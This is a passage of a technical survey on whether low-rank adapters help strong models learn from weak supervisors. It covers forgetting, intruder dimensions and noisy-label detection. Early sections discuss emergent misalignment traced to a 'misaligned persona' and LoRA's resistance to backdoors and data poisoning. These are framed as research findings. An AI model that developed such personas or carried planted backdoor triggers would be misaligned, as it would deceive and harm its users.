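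Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to a "misaligned persona", a direction in the model's activations that exists before fine-tuning. They think a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate solution for insecure code, so training strengthens the persona, which also produces some insecure code. The weight changes support this explanation. With LoRA, they aligned with the persona direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of this model has about 8 million trainable parameters, so if it had too little freedom, the limit was on the directions in which it could change the weights, not on how much information it could store.

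The result may not generalize. Drake and Eberstadt found no such peak at low ranks on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. Full fine-tuning also did not always prevent misalignment, since training on openly bad medical advice made 22 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. But the explanation is a problem for the anchor claim, because the adapter amplified an existing feature that was bad.

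Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compares ranks from 4 to 512 and reports that low-rank adapters were better at resisting backdoors, which are planted rules that link a trigger to a chosen answer, but worse at resisting poisoning meant to lower overall accuracy. The linear example suggests a possible reason for the resistance to backdoors. An attacker usually plants a trigger in a small share of the examples, so the rule is a weak pattern and a low-rank fit drops it first. A supervisor's habitual mistake would appear more often, so the same resistance may not apply to it.

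### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

An update can be far smaller than a rank-1 adapter and still improve a model's performance on a difficult task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix and recombines them using fixed random matrices. Training only sets how much of each random matrix to use, and many layers can share the same settings, so an update can have as few as one trainable number.

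The training method made a large difference at these sizes:

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning does to reach the same accuracy. They think this is because worked solutions contain a lot of wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised fine-tuning has to fit all of it. A reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and the model made four attempts per problem.

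Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, far too few to store the arithmetic and reasoning the problems require. The model must have had most of those skills already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may only have changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Larger models needed smaller updates to come close to their full fine-tuned performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were on mathematics.

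This is partly encouraging for weak-to-strong training, because if a strong student already has the skill that the labels point to, a tiny update may be enough to bring it out. Supervised training on yes-or-no labels might also lose less performance with small adapters than supervised training on worked solutions, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit.

TinyLoRA could also make the capacity claim true for random errors. In the earlier example of 20,000 labels, the error pattern takes about 14,400 bits to store, and a 208-bit adapter would hold almost none of it. A rule like the fluency grader's might still fit, but Morris and colleagues trained on correct answers, so their results do not show whether it would.

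### Is the truth more salient than the rule?

Defenders of low-rank training can reply that the truth may be more salient to the student than the supervisor's rule, even if the rule fits the labels better. A concept is salient if the student's pretrained features already represent it prominently. Burns and colleagues suggest that the desired behaviour should be natural to the student, so bringing it out should not require changing the model much. A restricted update would then favour the truth.

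In the linear example, salience does not affect which patterns the best rank-r fit keeps. If we doubled the scale of the input feature that carries the truth, the student could halve the matching weight and make the same predictions at the same rank. Salience does affect how fast the student learns each pattern. At the start of training, the pull towards a pattern is proportional to the scale of its feature multiplied by its strength in the labels. Suppose the truth has strength 1 and a feature of scale 2, while the rule has strength 1.5 and a feature of scale 1. The pulls are 2 and 1.5, so the student learns the truth first, but a rank-1 student that trained long enough would still end up with the rule. This reply is therefore a better argument for short training or a limit on the size of the update than for low rank.

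There is some evidence that in current models the truth is more salient than a supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. They infer that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

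Other kinds of mistake are easier to fit. Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same but put them all on the longest questions. The students started to overfit to the supervisor's errors much sooner than they did with a real weak model's labels. In an extreme case, they gave every question an extra sentence stating the supervisor's answer, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. None of these students used LoRA, but it would surely be easy for a low-rank adapter to learn to repeat an answer stated in the question.

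Burns and colleagues warn that human supervisors could be closer to the second situation than the first. Future models will have trained on huge amounts of human writing and will probably be good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. The rule "say what a human grader would say" might then be more salient than the truth.

### Measuring which is stronger

Researchers could test the reply's prediction by measuring how easily the truth and the rule can each be read from the student before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a 2021 result by Lovering and colleagues that supports this approach. They found that how easy a feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains predict how much it influences the fine-tuned model. *Probing as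 Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes the same work in terms of data. The harder the relevant feature is to extract compared with a misleading one, the more fine-tuning examples the model needs before it relies on the relevant feature. Ease of extraction and amount of evidence play the same roles as scale and strength in the linear example.

We could measure extractability by training one probe to predict correct answers and another to predict the rule's answers, then comparing how many examples each needs. We would have to test the probes on questions where the truth and the rule disagree, because their targets are the same on all other questions. We could measure the evidence by counting how often the weak labels match the rule on the questions where the two disagree. If the supervisor always follows its rule, the labels always match it, and only the student's prior preference for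 the truth can keep it from learning the rule. We would then expect the student to learn the truth only if the probe for correct answers needed far fewer examples than the probe for the rule.

Whether a student improves on its supervisor also depends on the mix of examples in their training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a supervisor that can come to rely partly on the background to tell cows from camels, because most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their linear model, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the student's and supervisor's training data. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited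 weak labels. A probe comparison from one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

If the rule is unknown, researchers could compare the two models' features instead. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* separates a model's principal features, which behave the same way on new data as on the training data, from the rest. Let y be the list of n correct answers, and let P_w and P_s be matrices that keep the part of any such list that the supervisor's and the student's principal features can express. The student's predictions then differ from those of the ceiling by an average squared amount of about

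‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here (I − P_w)y is the part of the truth that the supervisor fails to learn, and P_s keeps the part of it that the student will copy. In a worked example, the supervisor's squared error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16.

Leaving y out gives a measure that needs no correct labels. It tracked the student's error closely in experiments with 150 small molecular models and 52 language models. In one set of experiments, 28 smaller models supervised Qwen-7B, which was fully fine-tuned. The measure can help choose a supervisor whose failures a given student is less likely to copy, but it does not identify any particular rule or compare that rule's strength with the truth's.

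A measurement taken before training may also go out of date. Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels, which reached 72 percent accuracy on the pretrained student and 78 percent after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct labels easier for a probe to recover. They would have needed a second probe for the supervisor's rule, tested during training at several ranks, to find out whether the rule had become easier to recover by a larger margin.

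## Do low-rank adapters learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning?

At commonly used ranks, LoRA generally learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. However, a high-rank adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning, and an adapter can forget more if its learning rate is too high or if it trains on several tasks one after another. Less forgetting supports the anchor claim only indirectly, because researchers usually measure forgetting on material outside the training task, while a student with a weak supervisor needs to keep its correct beliefs about the task itself.

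### Learning code and mathematics

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" (Biderman et al., 2024) compares full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the matrices of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The comparison uses four datasets, one for programming and one for mathematics in each of two kinds of training. In continued pretraining, the model was trained on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. In instruction tuning, it was trained for up to 16 passes on questions with answers, about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics.

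"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the GSM8K math word problems. In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning clearly learned more than the adapters. After 20 billion tokens of training on code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 percent of the programming problems, compared with 22.4 percent for the rank-256 adapter and 16.2 percent for the rank-16 adapter. Full fine-tuning had reached 21.8 percent after only 4 billion tokens. On mathematics, the best scores were 29.3 percent for full fine-tuning and 20.3 percent for rank 256.

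The gap was much smaller in instruction tuning. On code, rank 256 reached 49.8 percent after four passes, and full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7 percent after eight. Lower ranks did worse, reaching 35.8 percent at rank 16 and 41.7 percent at rank 64 after four passes. On mathematics, even rank 64 reached 62.4 percent, close to the best full fine-tuning score of 64.2 percent. Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks are enough for mathematics because word problems in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. If so, low rank should reduce learning only slightly in weak-to-strong training when the student already has most of the ability the task requires. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the dataset is small relative to the adapter.

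Full fine-tuning may learn more partly because it changes the weights in many more directions. For continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 90 percent of the variance in the weight change. After 0.25 billion tokens, the number was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with more training. In one 4096 by 4096 attention matrix, it was over 1,500. However, there might be a low-rank solution that full fine-tuning misses because it isn't designed to keep the rank low. Adding a little random noise to a matrix also produces a change of very high rank, so a high rank does not by itself show that all those directions are useful.

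The learning rate may also have contributed to the gap in continued pretraining on code, because both methods used 0.00001 there and LoRA usually needs a higher rate. But Biderman and colleagues tuned the rate for each method, so 0.00001 may have been the right choice.

### How much the models forgot

To measure forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. These ask it to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and answer school science questions. Guessing would score about 33 percent. With little training, the adapters scored about 65 percent, and by the end of training the scores were as follows:

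| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 60.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 63.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 59.6% | 56.8% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot about as much as full fine-tuning, and only rank 16 beat full fine-tuning by more than about a point on both datasets. The mathematical web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which probably explains why all the models forgot so little when training on them. Weak-to-strong tasks usually consist of questions in English, so they may be more like the mathematics data than the code data, and LoRA's advantage may be small there too.

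The advantage can also take time to appear. Biderman and colleagues trained the same model on a mixture of about 326,000 conversations, mathematics problems, programs and other examples. After two passes, full fine-tuning scored 66.0 percent on the forgetting tests, and the adapters scored between 64.9 and 65.3. After six passes, full fine-tuning scored 62.1 percent, and the rank-16 adapter scored 65.7. The differences after two passes are small, and weak-to-strong training seldom lasts longer than three passes.

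### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

LoRA might forget less than full fine-tuning only because it learns less, since a model that changes little also forgets little. If so, stopping full fine-tuning early would give the same result. To check, Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting at each stage of training. If LoRA were simply slower, its curve would match the one for full fine-tuning.

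The comparisons below use their results at points where the two methods had learned or forgotten similar amounts. Each cell gives the score on the training task, then the average on the forgetting tests:

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% / 61.7% (20 billion tokens) | 21.8% / 59.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% / 63.1% (4 passes) | 49.7% / 44.6% (8 passes) |
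| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3% / 62.0% (16 billion tokens) | 22.4% / 62.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 62.5% / 59.9% (4 passes) | 64.1% / 59.9% (2 passes) |

On the code instructions, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and scored 18.5 points higher on the forgetting tests. Stopping full fine-tuning after four passes would not have closed the gap, because by then its score on those tests had already fallen to 51.2 percent, and it solved only 47.0 percent of the programming problems. In continued pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA ever did and had forgotten slightly less by that point. Biderman and colleagues cautiously conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

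They also compared LoRA on the code instructions with two standard ways of preventing overfitting, each at two strengths. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout randomly disables some of the attention between positions during training. Full fine-tuning with either method learned and forgot about as much as it did without them, although weight decay did worse in long runs. The rank-256 adapter learned as much as any of them and forgot less. This is a weak test of LoRA's advantage, however, because neither method is designed to keep the model near its pretrained weights. A penalty on the distance from those weights would be a stronger baseline.

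*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* tests the question more directly, by comparing models that perform about equally well on the new task. The MIT researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older model, small by current standards, on six classification tasks, and measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on a sample of pretraining text. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, adapters of ranks 1 to 64 scored between 86.8 and 87.4 percent, and full fine-tuning scored about 87.5. The scores were further apart on some other tasks. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six, so at least some of that difference doesn't come from learning less.

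### Intruder dimensions

The same researchers found cases where LoRA forgets more, and traced them to a particular kind of change in the weights. The explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds a multiple of one direction, u, to the output. The number σ is the piece's strength. The u directions are all at right angles to each other, as are the v directions. Full fine-tuning leaves the strongest pieces nearly unchanged, but LoRA often adds a new strong piece whose direction does not resemble any of the original ones. The researchers call this an intruder dimension.

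To find intruders, they take the ten strongest pieces of the fine-tuned matrix and compare the direction u of each with every u in the pretrained matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If even the best match falls below a chosen threshold, the piece is an intruder. A direction can differ from all the originals even though together they span the whole space, because a direction spread evenly over n perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/√n with each. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

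Intruders appeared in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest pieces, and neither did a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics. One plausible reason is that a low-rank update changes the weights in only a few directions, so it must change them a lot in each one to have the same effect. The researchers show that adding a sufficiently strong random direction to a matrix creates an intruder. They also found far fewer intruders when they froze A and trained only B.

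Higher learning rates produced more intruders. With rank-8 adapters on MNLI, models trained at different rates had similar test accuracy after five passes but very different numbers of intruders. Those with more intruders had forgotten more, and at the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount forgotten was 0.97 across these runs and 0.59 on Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task.

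High-rank adapters also had more intruders and forgot more when the researchers kept the scaling constant α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, although accuracy on the new task was about the same. With α fixed at 8, they estimated that a rank-768 adapter's update used fewer than 50 directions, while full fine-tuning used more than 400. An adapter of that rank can express any change to a 768 by 768 matrix, so a high nominal rank does not guarantee that an adapter behaves like full fine-tuning.

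To find out whether intruders cause forgetting or merely accompany it, the researchers shrank them after training. They replaced the strongest intruder in each matrix, σuvᵀ, with λσuvᵀ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and left the rest of the weights alone. The best-known result is for the rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics instructions. With λ at 0.3, it lost 0.1 percent of its accuracy, and the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33.3 percent. The other Llama-2-7B results were less favourable. Each cell gives the percentage change in task accuracy, then the percentage change in forgetting:

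| Instruction data and rank | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| Mathematics, rank 64 | +0.3 / −14.2 | −5.8 / −29.1 |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −1.6 / −37.5 |
| Code, rank 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −4.3 / −12.8 |

Shrinking the intruders always reduced forgetting. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring original piece of similar strength increased forgetting, which is good evidence that intruders are a cause of it. Mild shrinking reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases, but severe shrinking could reduce it much more, especially at low rank. In RoBERTa, setting λ to 0.1 reduced accuracy on MNLI by 18.7 percent at rank 1, compared with 5.1 percent at rank 8. This makes sense because a rank-1 adapter has only one direction in each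 matrix, so shrinking it undoes much of what the model has learned.

Intruder dimensions also accumulate. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate after the first task, but performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. If a student is retrained on successive batches of weak labels and the adapter is merged each time, a low rank might therefore be the worst choice for keeping the student's abilities, though one small model is limited evidence for this.

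### Which directions should an adapter use?

Later work confirms that plain LoRA still forgets, and that we can reduce the forgetting without lowering the rank. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add a penalty to the training loss, in a method they call LaLoRA. They first run the model on a few examples of the kind of material it should remember, and measure how sensitive its predictions are to each entry of the adapter. The model then trains on the new task to minimize

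task loss + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²

where θᵢ is an entry of the adapter, μᵢ is its starting value and Fᵢ is the measured sensitivity, calculated from squared gradients. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving an entry that matters for the old material is expensive, while the other entries can change freely. Since B starts at zero, the sensitivities for A are zero and the penalty acts only on B.

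Sliwa and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured forgetting with the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. They compared LaLoRA with plain LoRA and with a uniform penalty that treats every entry alike. These are averages over three runs:

| Method | Forgetting tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
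| LaLoRA, set to favour learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Uniform penalty, set to favour retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Uniform penalty, set to favour learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

The paper's text gives LaLoRA's best retention as 65.9 percent, but its results table gives 64.9. At least 4 points of plain LoRA's forgetting were evidently not necessary for learning the task. All these adapters have the same rank, so rank cannot explain the differences.

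When set to favour learning, the uniform penalty did about as well as LaLoRA, given that GSM8K scores varied by one or two points between runs. Knowing which entries to protect helped mainly when the settings favoured retention, and LaLoRA then scored 5.6 points higher on GSM8K. Moniri and Hassani similarly concluded from theory that a penalty works better if it is lighter in the right directions. But they meant directions aligned with the truth about the task, whereas LaLoRA protects directions that matter for other material.

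The test somewhat favors LaLoRA, because Sliwa and colleagues measured the sensitivities on examples from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting. But they also found that examples from only one dataset could reduce forgetting on all three. Their main comparison does not include full fine-tuning.

In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) change the adapter's starting point instead. They split each pretrained matrix into rank-1 pieces, sort them by strength, give the adapter a block of consecutive pieces to train, and freeze the rest. An earlier method, PiSSA, trains the strongest pieces, and another, MiLoRA, trains the weakest. Quercia and colleagues also tried blocks in between.

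Most of their experiments used an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it with rank-32 adapters on 11 smaller image datasets for up to 200 passes, then measured how many points of accuracy it had lost on ImageNet. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy on the new dataset | Points lost on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 7.1 |
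| Plain LoRA | 88.6% | 8.8 |
| LoRA starting from the strongest pieces | 89.1% | 6.5 |
| LoRA starting a third of the way down | 89.2% | 2.6 |

On average, plain LoRA learned slightly less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. It forgot more on nine of the 11 datasets. Starting a third of the way down the list reduced forgetting by about 70 percent and slightly improved accuracy. Starting from the weakest pieces was usually better than plain LoRA but worse than starting in the middle.

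This pattern is surprising at first, because deleting weaker pieces from the pretrained model does less harm. Quercia and colleagues found that an adapter's directions rotate out of their starting block during training and disturb pieces that are supposed to be frozen. Adapters that started at either end of the list disturbed the strongest pieces, which matter most for the old task, more than adapters that started in the middle did.

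The results on Llama-2-7B are less clear. Quercia and colleagues measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the tokens the original model would have chosen, so a lower score is better. On mathematics, an adapter that started three quarters of the way down the list reached 43.0 percent accuracy with a forgetting score of 3.61. PiSSA, at its usual lower learning rate, reached 39.5 percent with a score of 3.26. So using the middle pieces led to more learning but also more forgetting. It also made training more stable, whereas some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs broke down at higher learning rates. The summary of these results leaves out plain LoRA and full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether the image results carry over.

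### Does remembering other subjects protect beliefs about the task?

All the forgetting scores above measure performance on material outside the training task, such as everyday reasoning during training on code, or ImageNet photographs during training on pictures of flowers. But the anchor claim depends on the student keeping its initially correct answers to task questions that its supervisor gets wrong.

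There is good reason to expect the two kinds of retention to differ. Answers outside the task change only as a side effect, since no training examples concern them, but each label on the task pushes the student directly towards a particular answer, even when that answer is wrong. LoRA could reduce the side effects without weakening that push.

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, describe a model that changed on its task but little elsewhere. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 event types. The labels came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so this is not weak-to-strong training, but the student did train on labels alone, for one pass through 200,000 examples. Its scores on general tests of knowledge, science and instruction following stayed close to the original model's. On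 the headlines, the biggest changes were in how well its probabilities matched the labels and in which type it ranked first.

Ashkboos and colleagues chose which runs to report partly by their scores on the general tests, so a typical run may retain less general ability. The chosen runs mostly had low learning rates and small values of α. Still, they show that an adapter can change the model's answers on the task while leaving its general abilities intact. The model might have scored just as well on the general tests if the labels had followed a supervisor's faulty rule.

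The comparisons at equal task performance also don't support the anchor claim much. When the labels are correct, accuracy on new questions is the same as agreement with the labels. So if LoRA forgets less at equal accuracy, it has still moved as far towards agreeing with its labels as full fine-tuning has. If LoRA forgets less because it learns less, it would probably copy fewer of a weak supervisor's errors, but it might also learn fewer of the supervisor's corrections.

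Suppose we test a student and its supervisor on 1,000 new yes-or-no questions before the student trains on weak labels. The student gets 700 right and the supervisor gets 750, including 560 that both get right. They disagree on 330 questions, of which the student gets 140 right and the supervisor gets 190 right. For simplicity, assume that training changes the student's answers only where the two disagree.

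Without any anchor, a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly ends up with 750 right answers. Now add an anchor that holds the student back equally on all questions, so that it adopts the supervisor's answer on only a fraction m of each kind of disagreement. It loses 140m correct answers and gains 190m, so it gets

700 + 50m

questions right. This is never more than 750, so the student cannot beat its supervisor and its PGR cannot rise above zero. An anchor of this kind produces a positive PGR only if the pretrained student was already more accurate than the supervisor. In that case, it helps by limiting the damage from the weak labels.

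A student that starts below the supervisor has to accept corrections more readily than errors to beat it. Two hypothetical students could each adopt the supervisor's answer on 194 of the 330 disagreements. If one copies 42 errors and accepts 152 corrections, it gets 810 answers right. If the other copies 112 errors and accepts 82 corrections, it gets only 670 right. They agree with the supervisor equally often, and they could easily have the same score on every test of forgetting.

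A direct test of the anchor claim would therefore record the student's answers before training, then measure the share of its correct answers that it abandoned where the supervisor was wrong and the share of its wrong answers that it fixed where the supervisor was right. LoRA would help as an anchor only if it reduced the first share by more than enough to offset any reduction in the second. Researchers could use the same two measures to study what intruder dimensions do in weak-to-strong training. If shrinking these dimensions made a student lose its supervisor's errors faster than its supervisor's corrections, it would be a way to improve the student after training with little compute.

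One measurement by Biderman and colleagues does concern the task being learned. They had each model write 50 solutions to every HumanEval problem and counted how many were different. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the original model, and LoRA was in between, so by this measure LoRA stayed closer to the original model. But the pattern was the same for correct and incorrect solutions, so it isn't evidence that LoRA preserves correct answers in particular. The count is also crude, since two programs that differ only in formatting count as different.

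Mallen and colleagues' probes of their "quirky" models come closer to what we need because they tested knowledge of the task itself. LoRA's advantage there was slight, much smaller than on the forgetting tests after training on code, and it was in the models' internal representations rather than their answers.

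## Can comparing two adapters reveal which labels are wrong?

Comparing two adapters can reveal many randomly wrong labels, but it probably cannot reveal a supervisor's systematic mistakes, because both adapters would learn them. Even for random errors, a simpler check might work about as well. The two-adapter method with the largest accuracy gains also has GPT-4o check the labels, which is help that someone relying on a weak supervisor would not have.

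### Subtracting one adapter's loss from another's

Steele's method, Rank-Aware Curriculum Training (RACT), assumes that a large adapter can memorize wrong labels that a small one has no room for. It has four steps:

1. Train a rank-4 adapter and a rank-16 adapter on the same noisy labels.
2. For each training example, subtract the rank-4 adapter's loss from the rank-16 adapter's loss.
3. Flag the label as wrong if the result is below a negative threshold.
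4. Optionally, train a rank-4 adapter again on the examples that remain.

Suppose the rank-16 adapter has a loss of 0.3 on an example and the rank-4 adapter has a loss of 1.5. The difference is −1.2, which suggests that only the larger adapter has memorized the label. If both adapters fit the label, the difference is close to zero.

Steele tested RACT on two text and two image datasets with 30 percent of the labels changed at random. In the table, precision is the share of flagged labels that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong labels that RACT flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Flagging labels at random would give an F1 of about 30 percent.

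| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy, plain training | Accuracy, RACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.53% | 91.46% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 79.5% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 88.01% | 86.47% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 92.6% | 77.4% | 84.4% | 95.06% | 94.76% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 71.5% | 59.5% | 64.9% | 46.71% | 47.36% |

Finding the wrong labels did little to improve accuracy. On AG News, removing the flagged examples would reduce the share of wrong labels from 30 percent to about 4 percent, yet the final classifier was no better than one trained on all the examples. The classifier trained on all the examples had presumably already learned to ignore most of the random errors.

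It is also unclear how much the second adapter contributes, because Steele does not compare RACT with a simpler detector on the same data. Suppose we train one classifier on part of the data and flag every label in the rest that differs from its prediction. If the classifier is as accurate as plain training was on AG News, and its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, it will flag about 97 percent of the wrong labels and 8 percent of the correct ones, for an F1 of about 90 percent. The same calculation gives 81 percent for IMDB, 94 percent for MNIST and 59 percent for CIFAR-10, so RACT is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-10.

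RACT's F1 on AG News was also highest at the middle of three noise rates. It was 78.7 percent with 20 percent of the labels wrong, 91.1 percent with 30 percent wrong and 82.2 percent with 40 percent wrong. One explanation is that the threshold for flagging labels suited 30 percent noise. Precision and recall were equal at that rate, which means that RACT flagged as many labels as were wrong. If it also flagged 30 percent of the labels when only 20 percent were wrong, at least a third of the flags would be mistaken, and F1 could not exceed 80 percent. If it flagged 30 percent when 40 percent were wrong, the limit would be 86 percent. The reported scores are just below these limits.

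If this is right, RACT needs a good estimate of the supervisor's error rate. Steele suggests setting the threshold with a held-out set of known labels, but a weak supervisor can't provide one. The paper's account of the threshold is also inconsistent. Under the stated rule, a larger threshold should flag fewer labels, but it flagged more in the threshold experiment.

The two ranks have to be far enough apart. F1 ranged from 75 to 85 percent when the larger rank was twice the smaller, and from 84 to 91 percent when it was four times the smaller. But in weak-to-strong training on a large model, even a rank-1 adapter usually has enough capacity to memorize all the random errors, so the two adapters would differ only in how fast they memorize them. A much smaller update, such as TinyLoRA's 13 trained parameters, would be a better choice for the small adapter.

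### Letting doubtful examples bypass the adapter

Kim and colleagues use a single adapter and try to keep wrong labels from influencing it. Their method, clean routing (CleaR), relies on students fitting correct labels before wrong ones. After a few warm-up passes, they collect the loss on every training example and fit two bell curves to the losses. They estimate the chance that an example's label is right as p, the probability that the example belongs to the low-loss curve. They update this estimate after every pass.

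On the next pass, each layer uses its adapter for that example with probability γp, where γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise uses only the frozen weights. If p is 0.7 and γ is 1, an example goes through the adapter in about 8 of BERT-base's 12 layers. A doubtful example goes through fewer, so it changes less of the adapter. Kim and colleagues also penalize the model for moving away from the average of its earlier predictions, because the random routing would otherwise make training unstable.

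With 60 percent symmetric noise on SST-5, the five-class film-review dataset, clean routing raised LoRA's peak accuracy from 48.2 to 50.0 percent and its final accuracy from 46.1 to 48.9 percent. On BANKING77, the customer-question dataset, it raised the peak from 81.9 to 84.2 percent and the final accuracy from 77.5 to 83.5 percent. With 40 percent asymmetric noise on BANKING77, plain LoRA's peak was lower than full fine-tuning's, but LoRA with clean routing peaked 2.0 points higher than full fine-tuning.

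The gains were smaller at more realistic error rates. With 20 percent symmetric noise on SST-5, final accuracy rose by 0.6 points and peak accuracy fell by 0.6. With 40 percent instance-dependent noise, which falls mostly on ambiguous examples, final accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, although it rose by 5.0 points at 60 percent.

The random routing seems important. Kim and colleagues compared several versions on SST-5 using bottleneck adapters, without the penalty on changing predictions. Clean routing finished at 48.6 percent, compared with 44.2 percent when doubtful examples were excluded from the adapter altogether and 40.5 percent when examples were routed without regard to their loss. Routing deterministically by loss lets the student memorize more wrong labels, probably because some wrong labels look clean and then have their full effect.

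### One adapter for correct labels and one for errors

DeLoRA, Yuan and colleagues' method, uses two adapters of the same rank, 32, that differ in when they can learn, so it does not depend on one of them running out of capacity. Both adapters are attached to Llama-3.1-8B and train together, with a penalty on how much each adapter's weights change from one pass to the next. On pass t, the penalty is multiplied by t^h₁ for the "clean" adapter and by t^(−h₂) for the "noisy" one, where h₁ and h₂ are positive constants. The clean adapter can therefore learn quickly at first and slows down later, while the noisy adapter starts slowly and can fit the wrong labels later. DeLoRA treats a label as correct if its loss is lower with the clean adapter than with the noisy one.

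The first stage lasts eight passes. After two warm-up passes, Yuan and colleagues also train the pair to tell correct labels from wrong ones. They ask GPT-4o to label every text and keep the texts where its answer matches the given label as examples of correct labels. They create examples of wrong labels by replacing labels at random. In the second stage, they train a new classifier for six passes on the labels that the detector accepted and on new labels from GPT-4o for the rest.

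Yuan and colleagues compared DeLoRA with plain LoRA and with clean routing on the same model. For the small network's errors below, they replaced correct labels with that network's wrong answers. The last three datasets already contained errors. Hausa and Yorùbá are collections of texts in those languages, and AlleNoise has short texts in 5,692 categories.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Plain LoRA | Clean routing | DeLoRA |
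|---|---|---|---|---|
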